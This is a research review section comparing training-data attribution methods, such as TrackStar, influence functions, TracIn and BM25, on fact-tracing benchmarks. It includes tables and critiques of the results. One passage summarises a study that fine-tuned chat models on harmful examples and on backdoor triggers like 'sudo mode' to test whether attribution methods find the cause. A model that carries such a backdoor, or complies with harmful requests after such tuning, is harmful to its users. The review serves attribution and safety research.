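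Another approach is to subtract the score for a nearly identical query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare a training example's influence on a correct sentence, such as "There are few cars", with its influence on an incorrect one, such as "There are all cars". The two sentences differ only in the feature under study, so most of the influence of their shared wording should cancel out.

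### TrackStar

TrackStar turns every text into a vector and scores a training example by its dot product with the query:

TrackStar(z, q) = (G(z) / ‖G(z)‖) · (G(q) / ‖G(q)‖), where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

- ∇L(z) is the loss gradient at the final checkpoint, summed over all the tokens of a training example. For a query, it covers only the tokens of the answer.
- √V corrects each parameter's gradient using the averages that Adafactor kept during training.
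- P is a random projection that reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. It treats the model as 16 blocks, with 4,096 numbers for each.
- R^(−1/2) is the inverse square root of the mixed matrix. Applying it to both vectors has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them, as an influence function does with the Hessian.
- Dividing by ‖G‖ gives every vector a length of 1, so the final score is a cosine.

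A program can compute the projected gradients once, store them, and reuse them for every later query. For the whole web corpus, they take up 87 terabytes.

To see which parts matter, Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with the 8-billion-parameter model. On average, only 2.5 sentences stated each fact.

| Score | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score, in percentage points |
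|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Unit length and R_train | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| Unit length and √V | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71 |
| Unit length, √V and R_train | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar: unit length, √V and mixed R | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |

Scaling to unit length accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in MRR. Adding √V to a score that already includes R_train makes almost no difference, which makes sense because both approximate the Hessian. The mixed matrix raises the MRR by 0.07 but the tail-patch score by only 0.03 points, so it mainly helps find passages that state the fact, rather than passages that change the model more. BM25 and Gecko, a text encoder, have a much higher MRR than TrackStar, although the passages they retrieve change the model less.

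TRAK did far worse in this test, with an MRR of 0.001. Its factor of 1 − p uses the average token probability over a whole passage. Because gradients of the log-odds don't shrink as the model becomes more certain, tokens the model already predicts almost perfectly keep their full weight within the passage. When Chang and colleagues applied the factor to each token instead, the MRR rose to 0.122. TRAK scored much higher, with an MRR of 0.401, in a smaller test with 300 distractors per query. A method that works on a few hundred candidates can therefore fail on millions, which are likely to include far more outliers.

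TrackStar also did poorly in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), which tested it without the query-specific matrix on a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on TrackStar's ten top-ranked passages together changed the probability of a generated sentence by an average of 8.9%, counting increases and decreases alike, compared with 8.8% for random passages and 57.0% for BM25's. The missing matrix probably doesn't explain TrackStar's poor result, because it added little to the tail-patch score on the larger model. The test used only 25 queries, and it traced whole generated sentences rather than short answers.

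Berdoz and colleagues propose reversing the calculation by training one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then ranking training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This avoids storing a gradient for every training example, but the score is an absolute difference, so it can't separate proponents from opponents.

### Does the theory fit deep networks?

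All of these repairs assume that a well-computed gradient score measures something useful. Basu, Pope and Feizi challenged this for influence functions in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). Nguyen and colleagues give two main reasons for such criticism: deep networks violate the convexity assumption used to derive influence functions, and random choices during training change both the model and the scores.

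They measured the second effect on their small image classifiers by computing the scores for models trained with different seeds. When each model started from new initial parameters, influence functions had an average p-value of 0.352 on the digits and 0.575 on the photographs, so the score for a typical pair of images was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity between gradients was much more stable on the digits, with an average p-value of 0.003, but the actual leave-one-out effects varied a great deal. Cosine similarity must therefore be measuring, at least in part, something other than those effects.

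*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* explains the mismatch differently. It argues that influence functions in deep networks are reasonable estimates of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a small adjustment to the trained model, but poor estimates of leave-one-out retraining. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) adopts this view for models that have not converged.

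This answers the objection that the calculation is wrong, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model were trained without a particular document. Researchers still have to check the scores against that by retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accepts that influence functions approximate the PBRF, and the researchers validated their method by training 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. They warn that the scores may not predict the size of the effect and may miss redundant sentences that matter only as a group.

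### The case against influence functions in large models

Li and colleagues made the broadest criticism of influence functions for large language models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, then compared RepSim, which uses the model's hidden states, with three gradient scores: LiSSA, DataInf and a plain gradient dot product. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example was of the expected kind for Llama 2.

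| Test | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion, 5 classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammar exercise, 10 classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
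| Same backdoor trigger, 1 trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, 5 triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

A backdoor trigger is a phrase, such as "sudo mode", that makes the fine-tuned model behave harmfully when it appears in a prompt.

Testing whether categories match favours similarity scores. Searching for the harmful examples is a stronger test, because those examples clearly changed the model. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, but with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included the harmful examples. A method that ranks a harmless example first for nearly every harmful response has therefore missed the cause. Some doubt remains, because influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removing a single example. The 20 harmful examples are partly redundant, so removing any one of them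 may have had little effect.

The dot product's result for 20 harmful examples out of 250 is also suspiciously low. It succeeded 0.1% of the time, while choosing at random would succeed 8% of the time. This suggests that a few harmless examples ranked first for almost every query, as would happen if they had very large gradients. In the case Li and colleagues illustrate, both the dot product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first for instructions on insider trading. The paper's formulas don't divide gradients by their length, the correction that helped most in the TrackStar experiments. The results may therefore reflect the lack of normalisation more than a weakness of influence functions in general.

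Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is damping, the λ added to the Hessian. They argue that a large model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss is flat in most directions, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the score reduces to a plain dot product. LiSSA and the dot product give nearly identical results, which fits this explanation.

But low rank alone doesn't prove the point. In a direction with curvature h, the exact inverse is 1/(h + λ). If h is 10 and λ is 0.1, the exact inverse is about 0.1, but the approximation 1/λ gives 10. The approximation works only when λ is large compared with the curvature. The flat directions also matter less than their number suggests, because training gradients tend to lie in the curved ones. Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with simulated random matrices, not with the Hessian of a language model. They also did not test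 EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues found more accurate than a plain dot product.

Their second explanation is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients become unreliable near convergence. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with the plain dot product's during fine-tuning, so including the Hessian did not stabilise it.

The third explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This is true, but it isn't a strong objection to influence functions, because they multiply the movement by the query's gradient, which accounts for the movement's direction as well as its length. A more serious problem is that these scores estimate small changes in loss, while compliance with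 a harmful request can change abruptly.

Later work by Sindlinger and colleagues gives a more favourable result. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a particular grammatical feature or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, which was good evidence that it had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They applied three gradient scores, all normalised to unit length: a plain cosine, TrackStar, and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC). They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

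The top-ranked examples were, on average, relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the feature or fact itself, and the results varied by task. These models were much smaller than those of Li and colleagues, and the researchers trained them from scratch rather than fine-tuning them, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

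## Which method finds the passages that state a fact?

In tests on natural text, search methods that compare words or text embeddings have found the passages that state a fact more reliably than gradient scores. But those passages are often not the ones that most change the model's prediction of the fact. The main evidence comes from a 2022 study of a fine-tuned model and a 2024 study of a whole pretraining corpus. Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison.

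### Teaching a model new facts

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples from which a model learned a given fact. To grade a method, researchers need to know which examples those are. Akyürek and colleagues tried to make sure they knew by picking facts that a model could not produce and then training it on them.

The FTRACE-TREx benchmark uses Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express. The researchers blanked out the subject or object of each fact, which produced 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples, and fine-tuned mT5, a model with 580 million parameters, to restore the missing words. The queries are short sentences built from templates, such as "Mishal Husain works for", with the answer "BBC". The main results cover facts that mT5 learned during fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was not among its top three guesses beforehand but was its first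 guess afterwards. The benchmark treats every sentence annotated with a fact as a true source for that fact.

Computing gradients for all 1.56 million examples would have taken too much compute, so the researchers ranked only a small candidate set for each query. Each set contained all the true sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples. BM25 gets the same score as it would in a full search because the set includes its top results. The other methods rank far fewer wrong passages than they would in a full search, so their scores are upper limits on their full-search scores.

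| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| Embeddings, pretrained model | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Embeddings plus TracIn, fine-tuned | 0.585 | 0.617 |
| Embeddings plus TracIn, pretrained | 0.677 | 0.616 |

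BM25 has the highest MRR by a wide margin and the highest Recall@10 of any single method. Akyürek and colleagues write that it leads on both measures, but adding the embedding and TracIn scores together gives a recall of 0.617, slightly above BM25's 0.609. A full search could easily reverse that difference. Recall here must be the share of a query's true sources that reach the top ten, since the share of queries with a true source in the top ten could not be so far below the MRR. BM25 is therefore better at putting a true source first, but the methods are close at finding the rest.

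The comparison also favours the neural methods because the researchers chose the layers and other settings that worked best for those methods on the benchmark, but ran BM25 with its default settings.

BM25 again had an MRR of 0.776 on facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining. On those facts, the best TracIn score was 0.642 and the best embedding score was 0.512. This reverses the order of the two neural methods, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better in general.

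### Why word matching does so well

Both neural methods worked best with the embedding layer. At that layer, the embedding score is roughly BM25 without the explicit weighting for rare words, which helps explain why BM25 is better at finding a particular person or place.

TracIn at the embedding layer also depends largely on shared tokens, although it takes some account of their context. The result shows that word matching was the most useful signal either method could extract for this task, not that mT5 stores facts in its embedding layer.

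Shared names explain much of this. A query about Mishal Husain contains her full name, and a sentence about her employer usually will too. All three methods ranked a correct sentence first, but TracIn's next two results were about other people called Husain, a physicist from Pakistan and a man born in Kuching, Malaysia. The embedding method's second result was about a BBC sitcom.

TracIn was very good at finding passages that matched either the subject or the object of a fact, but much worse at finding passages that matched both. When Akyürek and colleagues looked only for a match with the query's subject, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints had an MRR of 0.995, compared with 0.883 for BM25. When they looked only for a match with the object, the figures were 0.887 and 0.857.

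The annotations also favour word matching. They are partly automatic and can be wrong. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays piano", one sentence labelled as correct says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prizewinning piece for piano. Writing for piano isn't quite the same as playing it, but BM25 gets full credit for finding a sentence with his name and the word "piano".

BM25 makes mistakes when a passage's wording is close to the query but the fact is different. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query states that Alloy Digital reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, and BM25's second result states that Alloy's platforms reach over 95 million. *FASTTRACK* also reports that BM25's precision and recall dropped sharply on paraphrased FTRACE-TREx queries.

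The overall result has held for other models. Park and colleagues used a smaller mT5 and found an MRR of 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. TracIn did far worse than in the original study, which suggests its performance depends heavily on the model and settings.

In 2025, Jiao and colleagues adapted the benchmark to models that read from left to right. They used 285 queries, each with ten supporting examples, and added 5,000 irrelevant examples. For Pythia-1B, BM25 had an MRR of 0.680, compared with 0.350 for the best gradient score (a plain cosine) and 0.231 for RepSim. For Llama 3.2 1B, BM25 had an MRR of 0.797, compared with 0.265 for the gradient cosine and 0.547 for RepSim.

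BM25's MRR rose further to 0.850 with Llama 3.1 8B. BM25 doesn't use the model, so the increase must come from another difference between the tests, such as the queries or how the researchers split the text into words. It isn't evidence that facts become easier to trace in larger models.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences is much simpler than pretraining on the web. Chang and colleagues therefore tested TrackStar, their gradient method, on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained themselves. They chose 5,415 facts to cover rare and common ones, and wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They always traced the correct answer, although the model got many of the facts wrong.

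The researchers ran two tests. In the first, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. These sentences were not the model's training set, so the test shows which ones would change the model if it trained on them. In the second, each method searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus on which the model had trained. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a text encoder.

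The tail-patch score, which measures the effect of one extra training step on a retrieved passage, is in percentage points.

| Search | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Annotated supporting sentences | – | – | +0.52 |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |
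| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko are far better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds change the model more than twice as much. TrackStar still finds a supporting passage in its top ten for about half of the facts, which is impressive in a corpus this large.

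The way passages were labelled doesn't explain BM25's lead. In the Wikipedia test, Chang and colleagues sometimes counted a sentence as supporting a fact because it named both of the fact's entities and came from an article summary annotated with that fact. They acknowledge that this slightly favours word matching. But for C4 they used a language model to judge whether each passage entailed the fact, and BM25's MRR was still about twice TrackStar's.

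More surprisingly, TrackStar's sentences changed the model more than sentences that state the fact. Part of the difference could come from averaging over ten results, since a fact has only 2.5 supporting sentences on average. Using one sentence per fact gives a cleaner comparison, with scores of +0.89 for the annotated sentences, +0.81 for BM25, +0.94 for Gecko and +1.90 for TrackStar. TrackStar's top result therefore has about twice the effect of a supporting sentence, while the top results from BM25 and Gecko have about the same effect as one, which is expected if they usually state the fact.

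Sentences annotated as supporting a fact come much closer to TrackStar's results when the model doesn't already know the fact. For facts the model predicted correctly, these sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.32 points, and the passages TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.69. For facts it got wrong, the increases were 1.10 and 1.42. Some of the gap between support and influence arises because a plain statement of a known fact teaches the model very little.

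The pattern also held when the researchers reworded the prompts. They put "The birthplace of" before the name instead of "was born in the city of" after it, and made similar changes for other relations. TrackStar's MRR fell to 0.299, while BM25's rose slightly to 0.603. TrackStar's tail-patch score was +0.79, compared with +0.22 for BM25 and +0.01 for Gecko.

### What the influential passages contain

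Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each query by whether they stated the fact or mentioned its two entities. For facts whose entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, nearly 40% of the results stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all queries, 62% of the results contained at least part of the answer.

Many of the other passages would help a model predict the answer from partial evidence. For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a comment on a song about Addis Ababa by a singer called Alemayehu. Neither passage mentions Shumye, but both link his first name to Ethiopia or its capital. Partial matches like these were more common for rare facts, where the model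 may have learned little about the person beyond the name.

Some passages share only the type of relation with the fact. The top result for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which could teach the model that places are often named after people with similar names. Other passages supply one step of an inference. The top result for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could guess Dutch.

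Other results have no apparent connection to the fact. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit", TrackStar's top result was a podcast listing about comics and films. The tail-patch scores are averages over all the results for a query, so they don't show how much of the effect came from name matches, shared relations or supporting passages.

The researchers also traced the 1,592 model answers that the benchmark marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer. Many of these answers were acceptable. The benchmark expected "comedian" for Ricky Gervais, but the model answered "actor", and he is both. Most of the passages for the wrong answers matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was often guessing from a name or some other association. A search for a single false statement behind each error would therefore often fail.

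**The effect of scale.** Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and over the course of training. They conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. This is plausible, but they measured how well TrackStar's ranking matched the support labels, which also depends on TrackStar's accuracy. For the largest model, longer gradient vectors were still improving the results when memory ran short, so the passages that influence the model may match the labels more closely than the scores indicate. The trend also rests on only three models, all trained on the same corpus, and a large gap between TrackStar's ranking and the labels remained in the largest.

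### Does the tail-patch score favour gradient methods?

The tail-patch score is the main evidence that TrackStar finds more influential passages, but it favours gradient methods. It measures the effect of a small training step on a passage, which lowers the query's loss by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of the passage's and query's gradients, with the optimiser's correction applied. TrackStar uses the same gradients, taken from the same final checkpoint, while BM25 and Gecko don't use them.

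That can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that this dot product should do best. In the C4 test, the dot product's tail-patch score was only +0.04, far below BM25's +0.83. TRAK, another gradient method, scored −0.02 in the Wikipedia test, so using gradients is not enough to do well.

The test may still be biased towards cosine scores such as TrackStar, which compare directions, over the plain dot product. If Adafactor's limit on step size applied to most of the passages, the steps would all have roughly the same length, and their effects would depend mainly on direction. The results don't show whether this bias or a reduction in noise explains the improvement from normalisation.

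### Removing the passages that state the fact

A test that removes passages and retrains the model has no gradient step in its definition. Park and colleagues ran this test on 50 FTRACE-TREx facts. Removing TRAK's top results lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's results and 12% for all the annotated sources. They describe this as the difference between tracing a fact and tracing a behaviour.

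The comparison had two weaknesses. The researchers removed about 18,000 examples for TRAK and for BM25 but only 10,780 for the annotated sources. They also measured each decrease from the original model's accuracy of 100% on the chosen facts. A second model trained on the full data with a different random seed would probably miss some of those facts, so the smaller decreases could be mostly noise.

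Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected both problems in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For each method, they removed 11,522 examples, retrained, and compared the resulting models with controls trained on the full data using the same seeds. The controls got 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient doesn't vanish as p approaches 1, so examples the model has already learned can still get a high score. For TRAK, which already uses log-odds gradients, they instead left out the factor that reduces the score of well-predicted examples.

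| Examples removed | Share of annotated sources removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, in points | Fall on other facts with the same relations, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds only | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |
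| Gradient dot product, usual loss | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |

In these results, the method that found more of the passages supporting a fact was clearly worse at finding those that influence the prediction. BM25 found 76% of the annotated sources, but removing the passages it retrieved caused a drop of only 15 points. EK-FAC with log-odds found 27%, and removing its passages caused a drop of 44 points. The removal results for BM25 and for the annotated sources each come from only three retrained models, compared with eight for the other methods, but the gap between BM25 and EK-FAC is too large for this to explain.

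But two gradient methods, the plain dot product and the published version of TRAK, did no better than the annotated sources. TRAK did much worse than in the earlier study, perhaps because Yu and colleagues computed its scores from one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten.

The last column shows that removing EK-FAC's examples also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations, by up to 15 points, while accuracy on facts with different relations changed by no more than 4 points. Some of the removed examples must have taught the model what kind of answer fits a relation, as the Gerlaw City passage might. But accuracy fell about three times as much on the 50 chosen facts as on the related ones, so the examples also had a more specific effect.

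These results raise doubts about the benchmark's labels. Removing all the annotated sentences lowered accuracy by only 9 points, but the model should have failed most of the queries if those sentences had been its only source of the facts. The model may have combined other facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Park and colleagues also suggest that it could learn a pattern of language, such as "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian", and apply it to Korea. Some sentences that state the facts may lack annotations. Finally, mT5's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so it may have needed only a little training on the format.

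## What happens to the ranking when shared wording is removed?

BM25 beat the gradient scores at finding passages that state a fact, but the tests on natural text favoured it because such passages usually repeat the names in the query. Researchers call this problem lexical-overlap bias, and it can affect a retrieval method or a benchmark.

A retrieval method has the bias if it ranks passages that repeat the query's words above passages that taught the model its answer. In the lighthouse example, BM25 ranks the travel blog, which names the wrong country, above the ferry timetable, which contributed most to the model's answer. A benchmark has the bias if the passages it labels as correct are mainly ones that share words with the query. Such a benchmark would not count the timetable as correct, nor a sentence like "Ships bound for Bergen steer by the Orvik light", which lets a reader infer the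 country without naming it.

If a method and its benchmark are both biased towards shared wording, a high score doesn't show whether the method finds sources or only matches words. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by changing only the wording, changing only the fact, and teaching a model false answers.

### Same fact, different words

Akyürek and colleagues built a second benchmark, FTRACE-Synth, to reduce the overlap in wording found in FTRACE-TREx. It contains 5,000 invented entities, each with a number and four written forms. The fourth entity, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The researchers linked the entities at random through 37 relations, such as birthplace and employer, and gave each relation two phrasings. A training sentence can therefore state the same fact as a query without sharing a distinctive word with it.

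Because the facts are random, the model also can't answer correctly by recalling them from pretraining or by inferring one from another. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

| Method | MRR | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 0.365 | 30.4% |
| BM25 | 0.877 | 52.0% |
| Embeddings | 0.996 | 97.1% |
| TracIn | 1.000 | 99.5% |

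Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten results that state the fact. BM25 usually still ranks one correct passage near the top, probably because some passages happen to use the same form of the name as the query. It does much worse at finding the others.

TracIn's lead is uncertain because, as with FTRACE-TREx, the neural methods ranked only a short list of candidates, so their scores are upper limits. They came out ahead this time, but TracIn might do much worse if it had to search all 3.19 million training examples.

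BM25 and the neural methods also split the text differently. Akyürek and colleagues split it at spaces for BM25, which makes "4-entity" and "entity-4" unrelated words. mT5 breaks words into smaller pieces, so the two forms can share the piece for the number. Some of the neural methods' advantage may come from this. Shared pieces can't explain a match between Arabic and Roman numerals, though. In one published example, the query is about what was given to entity-2686, and TracIn's top result refers to that entity as MMDCLXXXVI. But the answer is spelled the same in both texts, so even this match doesn't depend only on what the model learned about the numerals.

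*FASTTRACK* tests BM25 on 100 natural-sentence queries from FTRACE-TREx, searching a pool of 10,000 passages before and after a paraphrasing model rewords the queries. After rewording, the share of queries with a correct top result fell from 83% to 62%, and precision at 10 fell from 66% to 48%.

Even so, BM25 did far better on the paraphrases than TracIn did on the original queries, where only 19% of its top results were correct. Paraphrases usually keep names, which are rare words that BM25 weights heavily. The size of the drop also depends on the rewording. When Chang and colleagues changed their prompt templates, BM25's MRR rose slightly.

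The FTRACE-TREx benchmark makes several training examples from one sentence by blanking out different words. According to *FASTTRACK*, TracIn fails to find sentences that state the right fact but have the blank in a different place from the query. For example, the answer to a query about Mishal Husain's employer is "BBC". If a training example states the same fact but blanks out her name, its gradient comes from predicting "Mishal Husain" instead of "BBC".

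Akyürek and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each sentence the score of its best version. This may partly explain why TracIn did much better in their study than in *FASTTRACK*, where its best F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.02. The larger pool of candidates must also have made the task harder.

TracIn's low score for a training sentence with a different blank may be an accurate estimate of influence. Learning to predict a name from an employer may do little to help a model predict the employer from the name. If so, the sentence supports the answer but has little influence on it, and the benchmark counts an accurate score as an error. Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect with influence functions, whose scores fell sharply when a training sentence put the name first.

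### Same words, different fact

The opposite test keeps the passage's wording close to the query's but changes the facts. *FASTTRACK* uses VitaminC, a dataset based on factual revisions to Wikipedia. Each revision produces two similar passages, one that supports a claim and one that refutes it. The researchers collected 10,000 passages and checked the correct sources for 100 claims by hand.

BM25 had an F1 score of 0.55, and the hidden states of a fine-tuned BERT model scored 0.48. The paper's own method scored 0.91. It clusters the passages by topic, picks clusters whose keywords match the claim, and uses GPT-4 to classify whether each passage supports the claim. The method measures support from the text, so its high score doesn't show that it finds influential examples. It also makes mistakes. For the claim that Kerala had more than 20 confirmed COVID-19 cases by 14 March 2020, GPT-4 classified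 a report of 182 cases on 28 March as support, although the number could have been below 20 two weeks earlier.

The researchers did not run TracIn on VitaminC because they found it hard to turn the claims and passages into matching fill-in-the-blank exercises. The test therefore shows that word matching and embeddings do poorly on contradictions, but not that gradient scores do better.

Hidden states have this weakness partly because they still reflect a text's wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how reliably a model's representations distinguish a paraphrase from a distractor that shares more words with the original. Reliability improved only in the later layers. This is a reason to prefer later layers for RepSim when a corpus contains contradictory passages, even though the embedding layer worked best on FTRACE-TREx.

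**Fabricated articles.** Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, combine several of these changes in one benchmark, FakeWiki. It starts from 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist, written by language models, with five short questions for each article. The researchers then add three kinds of document:

- Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording.
- Retro-generated documents put the facts needed for the questions into a different context.
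- Anti-documents keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but remove or change the facts needed for the answers.

The researchers continued training nine language models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and the added documents. They then asked each model every question plainly and in four altered forms, and used retrieval methods to look for the source of each response. The table gives Recall@10 averaged over the nine models. Recall@10 here is the share of queries with at least one valid version of the source in the top ten results.

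| Form of the question | Best of eleven existing searches | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced according to a key | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Part of a role play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the researchers' own methods. SteerFuse compares the model's hidden states for a document with the output-layer vectors for the words in the response, then combines the result with a text encoder's score. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match responses with their sources, using hidden states, text embeddings or both. ScoringModel did best in every row, but no method did well on indirect questions.

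Unlike most of the other methods, ScoringModel was trained on 80% of the articles, with anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, and then tested on the remaining 20%. Its success shows that a retrieval method can learn to avoid misleading documents when it has labelled examples of them, but most real corpora don't have such labels.

ScoringModel's lead over the existing searches was greatest for the larger models, mainly because the existing searches did worse on them. ScoringModel found a source for 76.5% to 78.2% of the plain questions on all nine models. One text encoder, given the question and response, scored 77.1% for the smallest model and 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder doesn't use the studied model, so the difference probably comes from how the models worded their responses. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier suggest that the lead grew because larger models' hidden states contain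 more usable evidence about sources, but ScoringModel didn't do much better on larger models.

SteerFuse's results are hard to interpret. On plain questions to Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.4%, while the best existing search method scored 43.1%. But according to the paper, about 96% of the benefit of combining SteerFuse's two scores came from the text encoder, and combining them improved on the better score by an average of only 2.0 points. SteerFuse's encoder may have performed much better than the encoders in the comparison.

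FakeWiki also doesn't show how well BM25 would do. The only purely word-based method in the test is MinHash, which estimates how much of their combined text two documents share. MinHash scored 0.5% or less in every case, but it is a poor way to compare a short answer with a long article. If the answer contains 5 word sequences and the article contains 300, the overlap is at most 5/300, or 1.7%, even when the article contains the whole answer. BM25 doesn't penalise a match in this way.

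The measure also gives full credit to a method that ranks an anti-document first and the true source second, because a valid source is in the top ten. The averages therefore don't show how often each method ranked an on-topic document without the answer above a true source. The benchmark includes no gradient score, so it doesn't show whether gradients distinguish the two kinds of document better.

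### Swapped answers

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues collected short factual prompts with answers such as "Italy" and "Microsoft", set aside 10% of them, and put the rest in a fine-tuning set. They used 20 pairs of true and false answers, and replaced each true answer with its false counterpart in half of its training examples. They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 examples.

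One altered example trains the model to say that the cheese Caciocavallo was created in Canada instead of Italy. After training, the model also completes the unseen prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The benchmark uses such a prompt as a query if the model gives the false answer in all five runs, and the task is to find the altered training examples that caused it.

The example about Caciocavallo doesn't mention Ferrero, so a search can't find it by matching names. The search can still match "Canada", but that word also appears in true statements about Canadian subjects. A method that uses the model has more information to use, since the model may represent both Caciocavallo and Ferrero as Italian.

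The results include LESS, which adapts TracIn to instruction tuning. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS uses cosine similarity to keep long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients. In the table, R@50 is Recall@50, the share of a query's correct examples that reach the top 50.

| Method | R@50, Pythia-1B | R@50, Llama 3.2 1B | R@50, Llama 3.1 8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama 3.2 1B | MRR, Llama 3.1 8B |
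|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 0.765 | 0.785 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 0.766 | 0.881 | – |

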